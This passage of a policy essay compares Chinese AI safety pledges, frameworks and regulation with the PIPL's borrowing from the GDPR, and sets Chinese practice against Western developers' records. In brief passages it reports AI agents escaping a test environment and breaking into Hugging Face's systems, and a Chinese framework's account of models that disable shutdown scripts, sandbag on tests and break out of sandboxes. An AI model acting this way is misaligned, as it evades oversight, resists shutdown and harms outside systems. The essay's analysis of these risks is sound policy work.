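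Of the three decisions, this one most resembles what the Seoul commitments call for, because MiniMax found a dangerous capability and limited its release. The company also published an unflattering finding about its own security. But there is no evidence that MiniMax had set a limit in advance, so an outsider can't tell whether it applied a rule or improvised.

The word "domestic" suggests that the state influenced the restriction. A company concerned only with misuse might have offered the restricted capabilities to trusted defenders in any country, since a defender's nationality has little to do with the risk of misuse. Keeping the capabilities in China makes more sense if officials regard them as strategic technology or if export rules restrict sharing them abroad. MiniMax probably loses some foreign business as a result, which makes a purely commercial explanation less likely.

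Ma, writing in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted an expert who praised the new restrictions as "self-initiated", but the government may still have pressed developers to adopt them. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce graded controls on open weights. Developers that already sort their models or capabilities into levels would be well prepared for such controls and might influence their design.

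### The record of Western developers

Western companies have also broken or stretched their promises, and AI Frontiers describes global compliance with the Seoul commitments as "patchy". Google signed them but made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card. TechCrunch reported the following month that Google considered the release experimental, and Google published a card some weeks after the launch. A Chinese model with the same history would not be among the nine that SemiAnalysis counted as having results on time.

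Western companies have done better on the narrower promise to publish a framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025.

A published framework can still be weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese, against 65 risk management criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have reached only 52%. Nearly all failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The AIIA pledge has no promise to stop, but most Western companies' promises are too vague for an outsider to enforce. SaferAI scored only the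 documents, so a company with a poor framework may still test its models carefully.

A framework also doesn't guarantee good control over a company's own experiments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

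Western restrictions on dangerous models have lasted longer than Z.ai's two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Registration fits their business because they sell access and keep their weights private. A similar limit would force Z.ai to give up open release. The US government has also imposed restrictions of its own. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, a month before Chinese officials discussed similar powers with their own companies.

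The mixture of promises, official pressure and commercial interest is therefore not unique to China. The clearest difference is that more Western than Chinese developers have published frameworks that outsiders can criticise. It is uncertain how much more often Western developers publish safety results for individual models, because the SemiAnalysis figures cover only Chinese releases. A fair comparison would need to count American and European models by the same method, including minor variants and models from before 2024.

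## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The case for reading Chinese AI commitments in the light of the PIPL has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The PIPL combines borrowed European form with domestic substance.
2. Chinese AI safety commitments also borrow foreign form.
3. The causes behind the privacy result also act on the AI commitments.
4. Readers should therefore expect domestic substance behind the AI commitments too.

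The argument is inferred from two separate lines of research. Li and Chen explain how China used the GDPR, and Singer argues that China restates foreign ideas about AI in the party's own language. Their findings support the conclusion only if the same causes operate in both data protection and AI.

The premise about the PIPL holds mainly for supervision and the state's own conduct, because China also borrowed many of Europe's substantive rules for dealings between companies and customers. The premise about AI holds for DeepSeek's policy, which shares distinctive wording with the EU Code of Practice, but less clearly for the AIIA pledge. Most of the doubt about the comparison concerns the causes.

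Research on the PIPL suggests four reasons why it borrowed from the GDPR but did not copy it more closely. Borrowing from a respected foreign text saved the drafters effort and gave their law legitimacy. The state wanted to use personal data itself, so it avoided strict limits on its own agencies. The political system had no place for a regulator outside the party's control. Europe had little economic leverage to demand a closer copy.

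### Laws and promises

A statute with fines and a voluntary pledge without penalties may be too different to compare. It is hard to say what substance such a pledge would have within China.

The AIIA pledge may be better compared to an early stage of the privacy law than to the finished statute. The Personal Information Security Specification was also non-binding, and it let regulators try out rules that later became compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese research that traces a similar shift in AI governance from "soft law first" to a mix of voluntary and binding rules. On this view, readers should watch which promises the state later makes compulsory. However, people remember the voluntary texts that became law and forget the others, so a few such examples do not show that the pledge will become law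 too.

Courts could also give a pledge some legal force. According to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026), the court issued its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, covering subjects including deepfakes and algorithmic price discrimination. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault, and that developers must take more care with more autonomous systems. If a coding agent deleted a customer's records, and its developer had publicly promised to test it before release but didn't, a judge might treat the broken promise as evidence of fault, though this use of a pledge is not established.

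The texts also have different kinds of authors. Legislators revised the PIPL over several drafts and could weigh national interests against one another. DeepSeek wrote a policy for itself and, as companies everywhere do, adapted a foreign text to its own products. Its main departures from the EU Code protect its business of publishing weights.

This objection is stronger for DeepSeek than for the AIIA, whose secretariat belongs to a state think tank. The alliance also works alongside regulators. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The AIIA then told organisations, in its own guidance, to monitor such agents in real time and shut down any that behaved dangerously. Zhang and colleagues also report that five companies outside the original group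 signed the expanded commitments of July 2025, which suggests that the organisers could attract new signatories.

Even a company that writes its own policy has to consider the government's wishes. Zhang and colleagues cite the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who points out that the Chinese government is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator in the AI industry. A developer with these ties to the government may not need an order to know what officials want. But the government's roles conflict, because as an investor and customer it wants powerful models soon, while as a regulator it may want to delay them. A reader therefore can't tell from state influence on a policy whether the policy will be strict or lenient.

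### A model that keeps changing

When Chinese legislators published their draft in October 2020, the GDPR had applied for more than two years and its text was stable. Frontier safety frameworks are newer and much less settled. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing a collective action problem. If only one company pauses, its competitors can continue, so the pause may put the company at a large disadvantage without making the world much safer. METR's policy director worried that replacing clear thresholds could lead to a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single step seems alarming.

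These revisions make it difficult to say what a Chinese company has left out. If a Chinese developer had copied Anthropic's policy in full in January 2026, its unchanged copy would have been stricter than Anthropic's own policy by March. A second developer that had copied everything except the promise to pause would have looked selective in January but conventional in March.

Some of the foreign model is becoming law, which gives the comparison some support. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. A similar law in New York takes effect a year later. Together with the EU Code, these laws give Chinese drafters something more stable to borrow from. But the two state laws mainly require transparency, through published frameworks and incident reports, and each company still sets its own limits.

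Chinese developers have a worse record than others of publishing the frameworks they promised, though the numbers are small. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had failed to publish one. The eight included all three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the 20 companies, the probability that they would include all three Chinese ones would be (8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 5%. This is some evidence of a national difference, but MiniMax and 01.AI signed nine months after the first group and so had less time to publish.

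The comparison is also weak because the foreign models differ in prestige. European law was fairly safe for Chinese legislators to cite, but American AI companies are not, because their warnings about AI often come with warnings about China. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that described AI development as a race between democracies and authoritarian governments, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal seat where standards are set. Chinese drafters can still save effort by using a Western framework, but they gain less legitimacy by acknowledging it. This may be one reason DeepSeek's policy names a framework from Shanghai even though much of its wording is close to a European text.

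### No limit on the state to remove

The PIPL departs furthest from the GDPR in its rules for the state. This difference, the main finding about the privacy law, has no counterpart in the Seoul commitments, which apply only to the companies that signed them and don't restrict how a government uses AI. A Chinese drafter who wanted to protect the state's freedom would therefore have had no provisions to remove.

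This is the most damaging objection to the comparison, and it can be answered only in part. The PIPL also departs from the GDPR on who supervises companies, and that question does arise for AI. The AIIA pledge and DeepSeek's policy both lack provisions for outside scrutiny, much as the PIPL lacks an independent regulator. But these omissions leave the power to supervise with the companies rather than transferring it to the state, and most Western frameworks also leave it with the companies.

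The comparison is more useful for predicting what binding supervision would look like. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail, observes that regulatory independence "isn't really an aspiration" in China's political system. A proposal for an autonomous Chinese AI regulator would meet the same obstacle as one for an autonomous privacy regulator. However, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese standards let developers commission assessments from third parties, and envisage outside researchers auditing open models. China has not proposed the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic favours. An outsider could therefore find and publish a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, but a company or a state body would decide how to respond.

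The state does sometimes limit its own use of AI, as it did when it restricted OpenClaw. Regulators feared that the agent would leak data from government offices, so the limit protected the state as well as the public. Central authorities have similarly disciplined local officials for selling citizens' records. In neither case could an outsider enforce the limit against the central government.

### What the state wants from AI safety

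A government that wants access to its citizens' data has a reason to weaken a privacy law, but no similar reason to want a chatbot that can help a terrorist make a virus, or an AI system that nobody can shut down. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that a global catastrophe caused by AI would harm China's rulers as well as its people, so the Communist Party should favour a cheap way of making one less likely. It adds that strict rules at home would make China's appeals for international cooperation more believable. Thorbecke (2026) similarly argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the party is obsessed with control, so officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its hold on power.

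Official texts increasingly reflect this interest. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A new version of the framework later that year added preventing loss of control to its principles. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records.

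The Chinese state has other priorities, which may prevail when they conflict with safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the party's "unwavering focus" on the risks of information content, even in a framework that also covers open-source models and the labour market. A Chinese white paper on arms control discussed how AI might combine with dual-use chemicals, but Concordia AI notes that the paper did not address other weapons of mass destruction or the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. A government also gives up much less by making a speech about human control than by delaying a national champion's best model.

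The other reply is that the state may want some dangerous capabilities for itself. A government would probably want nobody outside a few secure laboratories to have a model that can design a pathogen, and it gains nothing from one that can evade attempts to switch it off. But China's security agencies could use a model that finds unknown flaws in software, both to protect Chinese networks and to attack foreign ones. The obvious policy is to remove or restrict that capability in the public version and keep it available to approved institutions. MiniMax's restriction of some M4 capabilities to domestic research institutions looks like this policy, although the company has not said that officials asked for it.

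Cyber capabilities resemble personal data more closely than biological risks or loss of control do, because in both cases the state can gain by limiting what others do while keeping access for itself. The privacy precedent should make a reader suspicious of claims that a restriction on hacking skills serves only public safety. It gives much less reason to doubt a Chinese limit on pathogen design, because the state has no comparable use for unrestricted access. American agencies have similar uses for hacking tools, so the suspicion is not specific to China.

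### Texts that Chinese and foreign experts write together

The phrase "foreign form, domestic substance" is useful only if the foreign and the domestic can be told apart. This was fairly easy for the GDPR, which EU institutions wrote without Chinese help, but it is harder for AI safety. In autumn 2023, AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that prominent Chinese and Western scientists had begun a safety dialogue that year, and that a group of them had co-written an article on the risks of frontier AI and policies to reduce them. Chinese scientists may therefore have helped develop some of the ideas that reached Seoul in 2024.

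Zhang and colleagues are another example. Their universities are Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan in China, Williams College in the United States and Oxford in Britain. They propose that China require frontier safety frameworks, and they fit these into the four phases of the country's existing emergency system:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** Developers set capability thresholds in advance and decide which safeguards each threshold will trigger.
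- **Monitoring and early warning.** Developers, regulators and outside evaluators test models regularly and watch for suspicious use.
- **Response and rescue.** A company restricts or withdraws a dangerous model and reports the incident.
- **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators find out what went wrong, and the company updates its policy.

Li and Chen might call this strategic acceleration, since the proposal uses a foreign instrument to advance an existing Chinese system. But the foreign co-authors helped adapt the instrument, presumably because they thought this would make it work. Adapting a foreign rule to domestic conditions is therefore not necessarily a way of avoiding its purpose.

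A sceptic can reply that experts share knowledge but lack the authority to make rules. Legislators left many proposals from Zhang and Ge's expert draft out of the PIPL, and officials could do the same with any proposal on AI. Joint authorship therefore weakens claims about a text's origin much more than claims about who will decide how to use it.

### The pull of the European market

If Europe could make Chinese developers follow its AI rules as a condition of access to its market, China's domestic priorities would matter less. The GDPR put little pressure of this kind on China. Li and Chen point to the small trade in information services and to the 2020 investment agreement between the EU and China, which dealt mainly with manufacturing. European privacy regulators had also paid little attention to Chinese companies, apart from TikTok, which the Irish regulator fined €345 million in 2023.

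The GDPR had some influence on Chinese-owned companies. TikTok, which had many European users, had to take it seriously. But TikTok could do so in its European business while its sister app in China followed Chinese law.

The EU's AI Act also applies to developers outside Europe that put a general-purpose model on the European market. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers over such models began in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy. A developer that does not sign the Code of Practice must show some other way that it complies with the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk.

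Non-divisibility is the most interesting of Bradford's conditions for a Brussels Effect in AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company would rather not train a separate one for Europe. If it removes dangerous material from the training data to satisfy European rules, users in Brazil and China get the safer model too. But a company can easily confine much of what the EU requires to Europe, for example by sending its safety report only to the AI Office or putting a filter only on its European service. European rules could therefore change how Chinese companies train and test their models while having little effect on what they disclose outside the EU.

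A company can also avoid the European market. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, though anyone can still copy the files. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from European downloads, so it may lose little by excluding Europe. A company that sells access through an API or wants European businesses to adopt its models has more to lose.

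The Commission's August 2025 list of the EU Code's first signatories included no Chinese developer. DeepSeek's policy contains much of the Code's language, but it has no reported promise to give the AI Office a safety framework or model reports. A company mainly trying to secure its access to Europe would have reason to include the parts that European officials can check. DeepSeek seems to have drawn on the Code more because the text was useful than because trade required it, much as China drew on the GDPR for the PIPL. The comparison holds fairly well on this point, but it could fail if the Commission began to exclude models from the market and Chinese developers found that they needed European customers.

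### How the state enters

The PIPL contains both the rules borrowed from the GDPR and the state's powers, sometimes in the same article, as with data portability. For AI, the two are mostly in separate documents, so a reader could study every clause of the AIIA pledge and miss the state's role.

The binding rules include the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, these require an assessment in which a company has to show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values and avoids discrimination. The draft measures were broader, but Teng (2023) reported that the final version covers only services available to the public and leaves out research and development. The legal translator Jeremy Daum suggested that the change might show Beijing accepting the idea of a race in which it has to stay competitive. The exclusion matters for the risk of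 losing control of AI, because a company can build and use a powerful model internally without triggering these rules.

#### The Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The CAC has not hurried to issue more binding rules of this kind. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that it has instead kept its influence through yearly updates of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 released the latest version on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) states that the committee worked under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes, companies and two bodies whose work supports the regulator.

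TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses risks that would be familiar to Western safety researchers. It describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and questions whether humans will be able to predict and control the speed and direction of the technology. One of its principles is that AI must always remain under human control, and it calls for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic risks.

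Other passages reflect domestic priorities. The drafters call promoting innovation the first priority. They list "illegal information" among the harms of a compromised model, and count export controls by "certain countries" as a threat to the safety of the AI supply chain. They criticise closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms, and open models because users can remove those mechanisms and the developer cannot repair every copy. A developer of either kind could find support for its approach in the text, but could not claim official approval.

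The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may follow it when they manage the risks of AI products, Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, told a state broadcaster, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Developers would therefore be unwise to ignore it. This kind of influence is hard to observe because a company that changes a model to satisfy a future inspection will often describe the change as voluntary.

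Officials have gone further with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, by moving from a general principle of human control towards specific duties for developers. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued a joint policy that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes as the first to treat agents as a separate subject of governance. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

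#### The ministry's benchmark

MIIT is developing a technical tool for supervision. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, saying that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs. The benchmark will test generative AI for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Chen reports that it will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and cover 31 risks in five categories.

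The number of risks suggests a domestic source, because a Chinese standard of April 2025, which gives technical detail to the interim measures, also covers 31. Zhang and colleagues describe these risks under five headings: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. If the benchmark is based on this list, its tests will mostly concern harms that Chinese regulators already check for. None of the six announced dimensions is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, although the value alignment tests could include some behaviour relevant to loss of control.

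The companies that help build the benchmark will have some say over how regulators measure them. This could produce better tests, since developers know their models' weaknesses, but it could also produce tests that their models already pass.

The binding rules and the benchmark fit the privacy comparison better than the pledges do, because they give the state the decisive role and put domestic concerns first. The framework and the policy on agents fit it less well, because they address loss of control, a central concern of foreign safety researchers, and do not obviously weaken it. Chinese officials plan a law on the full life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke. If it covered models that companies use only internally, it would close a gap in both the interim measures and DeepSeek's policy.

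### One precedent, or two

Even if every cause carried over, the PIPL would still be a single case, and China's competition law is a natural second one. The Anti-Monopoly Law took effect on 1 August 2008 and resembles EU competition law in its main parts. It bans agreements that restrict competition, bars dominant companies from abusing their position and requires companies to notify the authorities of large mergers. Its main fines can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover, the same percentage as in the EU.

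The original text also protected the lawful business of state-owned companies in industries vital to the economy and national security. A separate chapter forbade government bodies to restrict competition, for example by keeping out goods from other provinces. But the competition authorities could not fine a government body that broke this rule. They could only recommend action to its superiors, who were to order a correction. The PIPL similarly leaves misconduct by state organs largely to their superiors.

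Regulators have imposed large fines on private companies under China's competition law, including about 6.1 billion yuan on the American chip company Qualcomm in 2015 and 18.2 billion yuan on Alibaba in 2021. By contrast, an investigation of the state-owned carriers China Telecom and China Unicom, which became public in 2011, produced no fine. This supports the reading of the PIPL as a law with real consequences for companies and few for the central state. It does not show that the pattern extends to voluntary promises, because the competition law, like the PIPL, is a statute with fines.

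Not all Chinese borrowing follows this pattern. For more than a decade, China's limits on exhaust from new cars followed the EU's stage by stage. These rules restrained manufacturers, touched no sensitive question of political authority and served an aim that the leadership shared. In these respects, tests for dangerous biological capabilities look more like exhaust limits than privacy rights. But engineers can measure nitrogen oxides to an agreed standard, while nobody has an equally reliable measure of how much a chatbot helps someone make a weapon.

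Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how little a few cases prove. If we start with no idea how common a pattern is, and s of the n cases so far fit it, the probability that the next case will fit is (s + 1) / (n + 2). That probability is one half with no cases, two thirds after counting the PIPL, and three quarters after adding the competition law. If the exhaust limits count as a case that does not fit, it falls to three fifths. The rule also assumes that the cases were not chosen because they fit and that the next one is of the same kind. The AI pledges differ enough from statutes that even three fifths may be too high.

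### What each reading predicts

Chinese AI developers may instead behave much like developers elsewhere, copying common practice, avoiding expensive promises and becoming more cautious as their models become more dangerous or as customers and governments pressure them. If so, the PIPL adds little to what a reader could learn from the behaviour of AI companies in general.

The two readings often lead to the same predictions, such as vague promises with no independent enforcement, so the table concentrates on questions where they differ. The evidence runs to early December 2026, and much of the most favourable evidence is only a few months old. For example, Thorbecke reports that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish a safety document with independent evaluations of frontier risks, an 81-page document for its Hy4 model.

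| Question | If the privacy comparison holds | If the rival reading holds | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do Chinese texts leave out? | Limits on state power and independent supervision | Promises that cost companies most | The AIIA pledge has no promise to stop; DeepSeek omits most external supervision. Fits both, but the promise to stop fits the rival better |
| Who decides on a release? | A state body reserves the decision | The company decides, under the general law | DeepSeek's own committee decides, but public services need registration and export controls apply. Mixed |
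| Which risks do official tests cover? | Mainly content and other state priorities | Severe risks too, as models become more capable | The registration tests and the planned benchmark centre on content and reliability. Favours the comparison |
| How do official texts treat loss of control? | As a slogan with few duties attached | As a growing practical concern | More detail in each framework since 2024, and duties for agents in 2026. Favours the rival |
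| Do companies publish safety results? | Rarely; they report mainly to the state | More often as danger and foreign scrutiny grow | 3.6% of releases up to September 2026, then fuller reports from Tencent and DeepSeek. Recent change favours the rival |
| Who gets restricted capabilities? | Approved domestic institutions | Trusted users, whatever their country | MiniMax chose domestic research institutions. Favours the comparison, from one case |
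| What happens when a Western company weakens its promises? | Little, because domestic aims set the terms | Chinese companies weaken theirs too | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February; DeepSeek promised in December to withhold unacceptably risky releases. Slightly favours the comparison |
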